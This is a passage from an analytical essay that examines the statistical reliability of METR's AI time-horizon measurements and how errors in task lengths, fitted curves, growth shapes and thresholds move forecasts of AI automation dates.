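Still, an error confined to the newest systems changes the slope, and the change is larger when the trend covers a shorter period. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours in February 2026. That is 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.5 months. Cutting the last horizon by 36% removes about 0.6 of a doubling and lengthens the doubling time to 4.9 months. If the trend starts instead with o3, which had a horizon of 121 minutes in April 2025, the same correction lengthens the doubling time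 from 3.8 months to 5.

The estimates for long tasks may be wrong on average as well as noisy. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the second suite (16%), down from 6 of 14 (43%) in the first. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that if METR has systematically over- or underestimated the long tasks, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. No one knows which way such an error would go. Barry was able to measure the scatter of the estimates by comparing them with later human times, but hardly any human times exist for the longest tasks.

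### People who failed

METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts only. This leaves out some information, because someone who gives up after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish. Statisticians handle such incomplete times with survival analysis, which they developed for studies in which some patients are still alive at the end. Kwa agrees that survival analysis would increase METR's estimates of task length. METR didn't use it because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's difficulty.

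ErnestScribbler found that taking failures into account raises the horizons by 28–47%. Ignoring failures therefore mainly affects the level of the series, more than its growth rate. Even if the oldest system had the smallest increase and the newest the largest, the correction would add only a fifth of a doubling to the growth over the whole graph.

The correction for failures is about as large as Barry's correction for noise, and the two would roughly cancel for Opus 4.6. They don't cancel in the slope, because failures affect old and new systems alike, while noise affects only the newest.

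Human failures can also change the growth rate if the horizon is defined relative to human performance. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task at which an AI system is still more reliable than METR's human contractors. People, like AI systems, fail more often on longer tasks, so this horizon is the point where the AI's success curve crosses the human one. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

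The gap is large, but it follows from the geometry of the curves. Let the log-odds of success be $\alpha - \beta x$ for the AI and $\alpha_h - \beta_h x$ for people, where $x$ is the logarithm of task length. The AI's 50% horizon is at $x = \alpha/\beta$, and the curves cross at

$$x^* = \frac{\alpha - \alpha_h}{\beta - \beta_h}$$

When the AI improves and $\alpha$ rises by one, the 50% horizon moves by $1/\beta$, while the crossing point moves by $1/(\beta - \beta_h)$, which is larger. If the human curve is about 70% as steep as the AI's, the crossing point moves more than three times as fast, which is roughly the ratio of 6.8 months to 1.9. But the measure is fragile. The crossing point goes to infinity as the two curves become parallel, and if people failed for irrelevant reasons, the human curve is in the wrong place. The crossing point is better treated as a different quantity than as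 a correction to METR's doubling time.

### The fitted curve

METR assumes that the probability of success falls with task length along a logistic curve, which predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. But real systems occasionally fail trivial tasks. The fitting procedure heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, so even a few such failures produce a shallower curve, which reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

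Better results on short tasks can lower a model's estimated 50% horizon. When Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

Barry then fitted a range of alternatives. One gave every system's curve the same steepness. Another capped the chance of success at 99.5%, and another used the Weibull curve from survival analysis, treating a failure as a death. Some assumed no formula and smoothed the observed success rates. For recent systems, the reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Opus 4.6 is the most sensitive to the choice of curve, because it has the fewest tasks above its horizon to constrain the fit.

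Barry tested which curve predicts best by removing one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest, and predicting the results on the missing family. The curve with one steepness for all systems did best, so giving each system its own steepness seems to add more noise than information. Several other curves, including METR's, did nearly as well.

The choices also interact. Once Barry corrects for noise in the human times, the curves agree much better with one another, but they agree on a horizon well below 12 hours:

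| 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | All tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 11 min |
| The same curve, corrected for noise | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| One steepness for all systems, corrected for noise | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull curve, corrected for noise | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

The lowest of these is just below METR's 95% interval, which starts at 5.3 hours. Barry doesn't recommend any of them as the true value. But nearly all the plausible changes to the analysis lower the estimates for the strongest systems, so judging by the analysis alone, their published horizons are more likely too high than too low.

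The regularization mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 was an error of this kind. An overly strong penalty on steepness made all the curves slightly too shallow, which lowered the 50% horizons of weak systems and raised those of strong ones, by up to 20% for recent models. The mistake therefore made the trend a little too steep.

A more radical complaint is that the exponential trend and its doubling time follow almost automatically from assuming a logistic curve. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 took only each system's overall score and the list of task lengths, assumed a fixed steepness, and recovered nearly the same exponential. Someone from METR replied in the comments that many other curves give the same trend, and another reader pointed out that the trend depends on when a system solves an extra task, which no curve can determine. Those replies answer the complaint about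 the exponential, but the exercise still shows that a time horizon is close to an ordinary benchmark score that METR converted into hours, so the conversion deserves at least as much attention as the curve.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian studied that conversion in October 2026. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced the assumption with a flexible function $f$, which they estimated from the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks:

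$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

The left side is the log-odds that system $j$ solves a task of human length $t$, and $\alpha_j$ is the system's ability. The function $f$ is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can rise at different rates but never fall. Because all the systems share $f$, Nguyen and Fithian can read it as a conversion from human time to difficulty for AI. If $f$ were a straight line, the formula would be a version of METR's.

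On METR's suite, the difficulty of a task for AI systems rises steadily with the time it takes a person over most of the range, but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI system than one that takes 3 minutes.

The consequence for horizons follows from the formula. At the 50% horizon $h_j$, the log-odds are zero, so

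$$f(\log_2 h_j) = \alpha_j/\beta$$

The steeper $f$ is, the more extra ability a system needs to lengthen its horizon. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's graph. Nguyen and Fithian also find that a system with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have similar chances of success on tasks of every length.

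A second version of the model lets individual tasks be easier or harder than their length suggests. It also accounts for families of related tasks and for dependence between repeated runs. If repeated runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one system on one task would be all successes or all failures, but in the data 83% are.

Nguyen and Fithian tested both versions by predicting results on task families they had left out of the fit. Both versions scored better on all twelve measures of accuracy than the single-steepness curve that had done best in Barry's tests. Most of the improvement came from six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these systems' new horizons lie outside METR's original 95% intervals. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest systems.

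So the reanalysis barely changes today's horizons. It mainly affects estimates of growth between GPT-4, in 2023, and the first systems with horizons above half an hour. Part of that growth came from crossing a flat stretch, where tasks get longer without getting much harder. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential, though, and one of their results supports it. When they plot each system's estimated ability $\alpha_j$, suitably rescaled, the points fall almost exactly on METR's ($R^2 = 0.996$). METR's straight-line assumption seems to average over the flat stretch and to recover ability quite well, but it recovers task length, the quantity on the chart's axis, less well.

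Gregory Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size like degrees Celsius, so no graph can show whether capability itself is growing exponentially. This applies to Nguyen and Fithian's ability scale too, since equal steps in log-odds on one suite of tasks need not be equal steps in anything else. But a forecaster can do without a perfect scale of capability if the relation between the measured quantity and the forecast event stays the same as the trend continues.

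Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why $f$ should stay straight for tasks longer than those in the current suite, and getting from 30 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes another six doublings. Cotra gives a reason to expect it to bend. Debugging a single failing test is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project already splits into parts, and most year-long projects look like collections of shorter ones. If AI systems can divide up work as teams do, a system that reliably handles two-week tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size, and its horizon would rise sharply. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Cunningham has suggested instead measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need.

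### Linking the two suites

For seven of the 14 systems that METR measured again on Time Horizon 1.1, its announcement lists the old and new horizons side by side. The pairs offer a direct look at how much the scale depends on the tasks. These are METR's 50% horizons in minutes:

| System | Suite 1.0 | Suite 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
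| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The old systems have shorter horizons on the second suite than on the first, and the new systems have longer ones. If the suites differed only in level, every horizon would change by about the same percentage. A straight line through the logarithms of the two columns has a slope of about 1.26, so when a horizon doubles on the first suite, it grows by a factor of about 2.4 on the second ($2^{1.26}$). Dividing the first suite's doubling time since 2023, 165 days, by 1.26 gives 131 days, which is what METR reports for the second suite. The exact match is partly luck, because the full sets of systems behind the two figures differ a little.

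The link shows that the slope depends partly on the choice of tasks. Both suites are reasonable, were built by the same people and share most of their tasks, yet their estimates of how fast the same systems improved differ by a quarter. Neither suite is the true scale, so the link can't show which doubling time is right. A graph that combines horizons from both suites without converting them changes units partway along the line.

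Seven systems are a small sample for such a link, and this one depends on the two versions of GPT-4. Without them the slope is 1.03, and the suites give almost the same growth for the remaining five systems. Both versions of GPT-4 have horizons inside the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, where a small difference in success produces a large difference in minutes. This probably explains much of the difference between the suites. If so, the suites differ mostly in the horizons they give for GPT-4 and much less in how fast systems have improved since.

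METR changed its testing software at the same time, but the software seems to have contributed little. On the old tasks, the new software lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164. There was no clear pattern across the five systems METR compared. On the new tasks, three systems had almost the same horizons with either program.

### Saturation

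The 95% interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, extends much further above the estimate of 12 hours than below it because METR has many tasks that Opus 4.6 can do and very few that it can't. When one of the random samples behind the interval leaves out some of the few long tasks that the system fails, little evidence of failure remains to lower the fitted curve, and the 50% point moves to longer tasks.

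As a system comes close to passing every task, its estimate depends more and more on the shape of the curve and on a few guessed human times. This makes the other errors worse rather than adding a separate bias, and it is why most of the corrections described above change the estimate for Opus 4.6 more than for any other system.

Saturation can distort the slope in either direction. A shallow curve that extends past the longest task may give too long a horizon. Two systems that solve nearly every task will get similar results even if one is far better, which flattens the trend. A model may also have no horizon to plot. When METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without one. METR generally attributes such gaps to limited capacity, but whatever the cause, they fall at the end of the line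 that forecasters extend.

METR has been adding longer tasks, the obvious remedy, but each new batch has its own estimated human times and needs a new link to the old scale. Kinniment and colleagues mention this difficulty in the title of their November 2026 update, which describes the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

### Training on similar tasks

AI developers can get better at METR's tasks without seeing them. METR has published short descriptions of the tasks in HCAST, its main collection, and shash42 notes that the tasks lasting about one to four hours are mostly cybersecurity contests and machine learning engineering. A company could buy or generate practice problems of the same type. Only 14 tasks fall in that range, so one or two extra successes make a visible difference. Companies have commercial reasons to train on such work, and OpenAI has said publicly that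 it targets these skills in its Codex models. shash42 doesn't accuse anyone of doing this to look good on METR's graph.

Barry's comparison of public and private tasks tests for a narrower problem, training on the test tasks themselves. The 40% drop for Opus 4.6 looked suspicious, so METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench problems, and Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on other optimisation problems. This evidence is fairly reassuring about leaked answers, but it doesn't show whether the model practised on similar problems, which would help just as much on private tasks.

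Kwa thinks the difficulty is inherent in the method, because METR needs tasks that a program can check, and developers use the same kind of task to train models by reinforcement learning. Any task suitable for the benchmark is therefore also suitable for training. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than developers build for training.

If models have become better at self-contained, checkable software tasks, the horizon is right about those tasks, but it is an error to take it as a measure of software work in general. METR has found that its agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Horizons can also be very different in other fields. Those for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*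 (2025).

Developers have put more and more effort into training on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so the gap between those tasks and ordinary work has probably widened. If so, METR's trend is steeper than the trend for ordinary work, whereas a constant gap would affect only the trend's level. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some indirect support. The three measures on which it found a speed-up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and companies have focused their training. It warns that tasks without these two properties may not have sped up as much. No one has estimated how much of METR's slope comes from the widening gap, and none of the reanalyses of METR's data could, since they all use the same tasks.

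Other benchmarks are only a limited check on METR's graph. A critic of the graph, commenting on the website of the AI newsletter Transformer, argues that many of them also rely on guesses about how long tasks take humans, and that companies train their models just as hard for them.

### How well the slope holds up

Despite this list, Kwa still defends the trend. In Kwa's view, the most important numbers were the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the date when the trend reaches a horizon of one working month, and neither depends on an accurate horizon for any particular system. It makes little difference whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. The tasks in the original suite span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so even an error that grows with task length would have little effect on the trend's slope.

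A factor of 10,000 is about 13.3 doublings. If METR had overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest, it would have counted 14.3 doublings, and its doubling time would be about 7% too short.

Reanalysis supports the same conclusion. ErnestScribbler's estimate of the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, and accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people widened the intervals around the time horizons by only 14%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's paper, reported an earlier check that dropped the tasks that take people only seconds. On the remaining tasks, the growth rate for 2023–2025 was within 11% of the rate for the full period.

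This is a strong defence of the long-run slope against errors in human times. It is weaker for the steeper recent slope that forecasters now use, because the same error at the top of the scale makes up a larger share of the rise over a shorter period. The recent data also don't determine the shape of the trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Jonas Moss, 2026) fitted four different growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 results. All four fit the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

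The one bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test, that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, could also change the recent slope noticeably. If the people who attempted the longest tasks were twice as fast as those who attempted the shortest, there would have been 8.7 doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 instead of 7.7, and the doubling time would be 4 months instead of 4.5. In Time Horizon 1.1, this bias would come mainly from tasks shorter than eight hours, because METR timed people on so few longer ones.

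There is some reason to think the people differed between tasks. METR says the contractors who attempted its software tasks had more experience than those who attempted the machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. More experienced people aren't necessarily faster, and the machine learning tasks include some of the longest in the suite, so the bias might even be in the opposite direction. To find out, an analyst would have to know who made each attempt and compare the same people on short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

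## How errors in the series move the forecast date

The date formula multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings still to come. An error in the present horizon therefore affects the date differently from an error in the doubling time. Write the wait in months as

$$m = D \log_2\frac{T}{H_0}$$

If the true horizon is smaller than the measured one by a factor $b$, the wait becomes

$$D\log_2\frac{bT}{H_0} = m + D\log_2 b$$

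A level error of a given size moves the date by the same number of months, however far away the threshold is. In the earlier example, with 12 hours now, a threshold of 2,000 hours and a doubling time of 4 months, the wait was about 30 months. If Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was really 6 hours rather than 12, the date moves back by one doubling, or 4 months. Even a tenfold error moves it by only 13 months. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, looks too wide to be useful as a measurement, but the low end makes the date only 5 months later and the high end only 10 months earlier.

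An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally. If the doubling time is 7 months instead of 4, the 7.4 doublings needed to reach the threshold take about 52 months, and the forecast moves from summer 2028 to summer 2030. Each month of error in the doubling time moves the date by 7.4 months, and would move it further if the threshold were higher.

Some level errors also change the slope. In his reanalysis for METR (2026), Barry's noise correction lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 by about 0.6 of a doubling, which on its own delays the forecast date by nearly 3 months. The correction also lengthens the estimated doubling time since GPT-4, bringing the full delay to about 6 months.

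### Thresholds

A wrong threshold moves the forecast date in the same way as a wrong level. If the event needs a horizon $c$ times longer than the forecaster assumed, the wait grows by $D\log_2 c$. But plausible thresholds can differ by a factor of a thousand, while nobody thinks METR's measurement of its own tasks is off by that much. In December 2025 Kokotajlo, writing for the AI Futures Project, wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough for an Automated Coder, or whether it would take a horizon of 100 years. Those horizons differ by a factor of 1,200, or about ten doublings. That is 41 months of uncertainty if each doubling takes 4 months, and six years if each takes 7 months.

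A gap between benchmark tasks and real work can count as either kind of error. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated 80% horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own internal work, and finds the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. If that ratio were constant, it would delay the forecast date by about five doublings, or 20 to 21 months at the 4-month rate, which is much less than an error of that size might suggest. But Naam also argues that the gap is growing. In that case, the doubling time is longer for real work than for benchmark tasks, which lengthens the whole wait until the forecast date.

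In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss separates two meanings of 80% success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon is 21.1 minutes if it means an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length, but 0.8 minutes if it means an 80% chance on a random task of that length. The second is harder to reach because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate. With exponential growth, switching from the first meaning to the second moves Moss's date for a one-month horizon from February 2029 to October 2030. That is 20 months, although Moss writes in the summary that the distinction changes timelines by no more than about a year. The formula also gives 20 months, since a factor of 26 is 4.7 doublings and Moss's doubling time is 4.3 months. However, a statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, so it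 is unclear whether the level is really that far off.

### Where the fitted line begins

The doubling time depends on which systems the forecaster includes. With $x_i$ for release dates and $y_i$ for the logarithms of the horizons, the least-squares slope is

$$\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

A system's effect on the slope is proportional to its distance from the average date $\bar x$. GPT-2 therefore has a large effect on a line that starts in 2019, but none on a line that starts in 2024, which leaves it out. If growth sped up between those years, the slope of the longer line averages the slower early growth with the faster recent growth.

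The doubling times that METR (2026) published with Time Horizon 1.1 show what this does to the running example:

| First year of the fit | Doubling time | Wait from 12 hours to 2,000 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 48 months | Early 2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 32 months | Autumn 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 22 months | End of 2027 |

The choice of starting year moves the forecast date by more than two years. For comparison, METR's 95% interval for the middle row, 107 to 161 days, gives waits of 26 to 39 months, a range of about 13 months.

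Starting the trend line later makes it more relevant to the present but less precise. If systems come out at a steady rate, the standard error of the slope is proportional to $L^{-3/2}$, where $L$ is the length of the period. Cutting the period from six years to two therefore makes the standard error about five times larger. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their own 2024–2025 trend because it rested on seven systems. METR's intervals for the doubling time don't capture this problem well, because they keep the set of systems fixed.

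Which period to use depends on why growth sped up, so more statistics won't settle it. The essay *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent pace to AI companies rapidly scaling reinforcement learning, and predicts that the speedup will fade in 2026 or 2027, once that training takes up a large share of their compute. Kokotajlo leaned the same way in December 2025. On this view the fast period is a one-off gain. If horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years and then every 7 months again, they would stay about ten times longer than on the old trend, or roughly two years ahead of it. In the running example, a 4-month doubling time until the end of 2026 and a 7-month one afterwards gives a wait of 44 months, much closer to the slow forecast than to the fast one.

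So far the slowdown has not been obvious. By February, Opus 4.6 had already covered more than half the doublings Cotra expected for all of 2026. In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, and Lifland and colleagues report that METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If this speedup applied directly to horizons, it would cut a 30-month wait to 15 months, with a range of 10 to 23. That is a large assumption, since the estimate concerns one company's overall progress, but the calculation shows that uncertainty in the growth rate moves the forecast date much more than errors in any single horizon do.

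### Doublings that speed up or slow down

The date formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Suppose instead that each takes $r$ times as long as the one before. With $n = \log_2(T/H_0)$ doublings to go, the waits form a geometric series:

$$m = D\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last ($r = 0.9$), growth is faster than exponential. If each takes 10% more ($r = 1.1$), it is slower. Starting from 12 hours, the waits in months are:

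| Threshold | Doublings | 4 months, each 10% shorter | 4 months, constant | 4 months, each 10% longer | 7 months, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 27 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 22 | 30 | 41 | 52 |
| Ten years | 10.7 | 27 | 43 | 71 | 75 |
| A hundred years | 14.0 | 31 | 56 | 112 | 98 |

A 10% change per doubling would be almost impossible to detect in a few noisy data points. It hardly affects the forecast date for a one-month threshold, but it makes the difference between 2028 and 2035 for a hundred-year threshold.

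The shape of growth also changes how much the other errors matter. If $r$ is below 1, infinitely many doublings fit into $D/(1-r)$ months, which is 40 months here. The forecast then reaches every threshold by the middle of 2029, so a forecaster who is confident of accelerating growth has little reason to worry about where the threshold is set. Errors in the level also move the date less. One more doubling at the end of the wait to 2,000 hours takes $Dr^n$ months, which is 1.8 months with accelerating growth, 4 with constant growth and 8 with slowing growth.

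The AI Futures Project prefers accelerating growth because if AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, their horizon will be infinite, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. This is a good argument that growth will accelerate eventually, but it doesn't establish when, and the forecast date depends on the timing. Kokotajlo was also reluctant to read the recent speed-up as the start of this acceleration, partly because other benchmarks sped up at the same time and the argument doesn't apply to them.

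METR makes a similar argument in the opposite direction, against fitting a curve that levels off. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. METR also sees no sign of a slowdown to fit. Both arguments depend on the part of the curve that nobody has observed.

Moss's four growth curves, which fit the past about equally well, give these average dates for the 50% horizon to cross two thresholds:

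| Shape of growth | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law, accelerating | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic, accelerating | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

Without the last shape, the dates are 10 months apart for the lower threshold and 31 months apart for the higher one. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The data barely changed the initial assumption about that date, so they contained almost no information about it. Someone from METR objected in the comments that results back to 2019 would rule out some of the shapes. Moss then added the older systems, and the shapes still fitted about equally well.

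The AI Futures Model has a parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", for whether each doubling is easier or harder than the last. In January 2026 Kwa wrote for METR that this one number can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to set it. The parameter also allows doublings to get harder, which would push the date past 2050. The range is wider than in the table above partly because the model counts doublings in effective compute instead of months. It also assumes that growth in compute and staff will slow, so even if each doubling needs the same increase in effective compute, each takes longer than the last. The older *AI 2027* trend model was less sensitive. With its median parameters, the superhuman coder came in January 2027 if growth accelerated and September 2028 if it didn't.

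### If compute growth slows

Slower growth needn't come from the tasks getting harder. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the observation that horizons and compute have both grown exponentially since 2019. They let the horizon $Y$ depend on training compute $C$ multiplied by algorithmic efficiency $A$, and they assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute ($E$):

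$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

In this model, algorithms eventually improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, the growth rate of the horizon is a constant multiple of the growth rate of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon and doubles its doubling time.

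They tested one part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share algorithms. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, with similar slopes in both families ($R^2 = 0.91$), though the trend flattened somewhat at the top of the range. They estimated most of these horizons from other benchmarks, and they don't consider the result decisive.

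They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. Under these projections, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives 7 years later than the simple trend implies, because the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% one and more of its growth has to happen at the slower rate. If the flattening at the top of their data is real, the delays are longer still, and even a one-week horizon is delayed by 7 years instead of 2.

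These delays depend heavily on the baseline. Whitfill and colleagues used the long-run trend, on which the horizon was still under a month when the slowdown began. At the 4-month rate, a system with a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 reaches a one-month horizon in spring 2027, before the projected slowdown, so that date is not delayed. If the doubling time rises from 4 months to 8 at the start of 2028, the one-year threshold slips by only 6 months, but the hundred-year threshold slips by almost three years.

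A more basic objection is that the model assumes only compute limits research. AI systems that do the work of researchers therefore can't speed up progress, which rules out the feedback that METR thought it saw at Anthropic in November. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by an estimated 45%, instead of 50%. *METR Time Horizons* raises another doubt. Horizons grew faster in 2024 and 2025 without compute growing faster, so the fixed ratio between the two may already have broken down. The result is best read as showing how much forecast horizon growth could fall if compute growth slows and nothing replaces it.

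### A model without time horizons

Kwa thought the AI Futures Model was far too sensitive to the shape of the horizon trend, and in February 2026 he built a simpler one that doesn't use horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. Its main quantity is $f$, the fraction of AI research and development tasks that AI can do:

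$$f = \sigma\big(v(\log CS - \log E_{hac})\big), \qquad S' = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}$$

In the first equation, $C$ is compute, $S$ is software efficiency, $E_{hac}$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The second equation gives the growth of $S$. People ($L$) work only on the tasks AI can't do, so as $f$ rises they concentrate on fewer tasks and research speeds up. The exponent $\beta$ sets how quickly further improvements get harder.

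Kwa's model gives a median date of 2032 for 99% automation. He deliberately made it conservative by assuming that capability never grows faster than exponentially and that AI never automates every task. He reports that most parameters have modest effects. The two that delay the date most are $\beta$ and $1/v$, which measures how much more effective compute each step of automation needs. Raising $\beta$ to 0.9 moves the date to 2034. Slow automation alone would push the date past 2036 only if $1/v$ were above 3.6. At that value, effective compute must grow 37-fold to take AI from half the tasks to 73% of them.

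A rough calculation shows where the sensitivity went. Automation rises in log-odds, and getting from 37.5% to 99% takes about 5.1 units. With $g$ for the yearly growth of $\log CS$, the wait is about

$$\frac{5.1}{v\,g}$$

Kwa starts with software improving 5-fold a year and compute growing 2.6-fold, so $g$ is 2.6. The middle of his range for $1/v$ then gives 5.7 years and a date in 2031, close to the full model's date. The ends of the range, 1.5 and 4.2, give 2029 and 2034. This calculation ignores the speed-up from automation and the slowdown in compute, but like the horizon formula, it divides a distance by a rate.

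Kwa's model extrapolates over a shorter and better grounded distance, because it starts from a share of real work and ends at nearly all of it. A horizon forecast has to end at a task length whose connection to automation can only be guessed. That uncertainty remains in Kwa's model, in the value of $v$, and one of the ways he suggests for estimating $v$ is to use time horizons. He also describes the parameters as educated guesses and spent about 15 hours on the whole project, so the narrower range of dates is partly a result of the ranges he chose. He concludes more broadly that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it, which is a much weaker claim than a specific date and easier to defend.

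### What a narrow interval leaves out

Kwa and colleagues tested their extrapolation to a one-month horizon by perturbing the data 10,000 times in each of several ways. They resampled tasks, runs and systems, tried ten combinations of analysis settings, and multiplied every task length by a random factor. This produced their two-year interval around mid-2029, which is meant to contain the date with 80% probability.

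Most of these disturbances are random errors, which largely average out. Overestimating the length of all the long tasks would be a systematic error, which would need a different test. None of the disturbances changes the threshold, which is one month in every run, or the assumption of exponential growth. When Kwa and colleagues used only the 2024–2025 trend, half the probability fell in 2027 or earlier, before the main interval begins.

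The law of total variance makes the omission precise. If $M$ stands for the choice of model, the variance of the date is

$$\mathrm{Var}(m) = \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(m \mid M)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[m \mid M])$$

A statistical interval from one growth model leaves out the disagreement between models. For the 125-year threshold, Moss's 95% interval is June 2031 to October 2033 with exponential growth, and July 2028 to March 2032 with quadratic growth. The average date under quadratic growth, December 2029, is about 18 months before the exponential interval begins. If both models get equal weight and their distributions are roughly normal, the disagreement between them makes up nearly three quarters of the total variance for this threshold and more than half for the one-month threshold. Moss's intervals are also too narrow because Moss treats the human times as exact.

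More data from METR would shrink the first term. It would shrink the second only if the new points happened to distinguish between the shapes, and it would not resolve a dispute over the threshold.

### Dates that hold up

The formula is much more reliable over short distances. Going from a 12-hour horizon to a 24-hour one takes a single doubling, so using a doubling time of 7 months instead of 4 moves the answer by only 3 months, and a 10% change in later doublings doesn't affect it. The main worry is an error in the current level. If the true horizon is 6 hours, the wait is 8 months instead of 4, and if it is 24 hours, the threshold has already passed. Few plans depend on a difference of that size. The forecast for the one-month threshold is also fairly reliable once the growth rate is settled, as the small spread across the first row of waits shows.

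Forecasts of the measured quantity itself are safer still, even over longer distances. Suppose the forecast is only of when a system will score 100 hours on METR's suite, not of what it could do at work. A constant error doesn't change the date, because it affects today's score and the target equally. Neither does an error that stretches the scale. If the suite measures each true doubling as 1.1 doublings, there are 1.1 times as many doublings to wait for, but each takes 1/1.1 as long. The forecaster also doesn't have to decide what score would amount to automation. The only remaining source of error is the future growth rate, which Cotra soon thought she had set too low.

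The task suite must be able to measure the score being forecast. METR measured a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, only 0.4 of a doubling below the 16 hours above which it later called its measurements unreliable. At one doubling every four months, the trend would have reached that limit in less than two months.

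## What replications and multi-site studies found in psychology

METR's error ranges show how much its results might vary with another sample of its own tasks and runs, but not how much they might vary if a different group had written the tasks, timed the people and run the tests. Psychology faced the same problem in the early 2010s, when many of its best-known findings had each come from a single laboratory and few people had tried to repeat them. Researchers have since tried to repeat hundreds of these findings, some in dozens of laboratories at once.

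### Effects that shrank

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading psychology journals. The teams used the original materials where they could get them, asked the original researchers to review their plans, and registered the plans publicly. They tested enough people to have, on average, a 92% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

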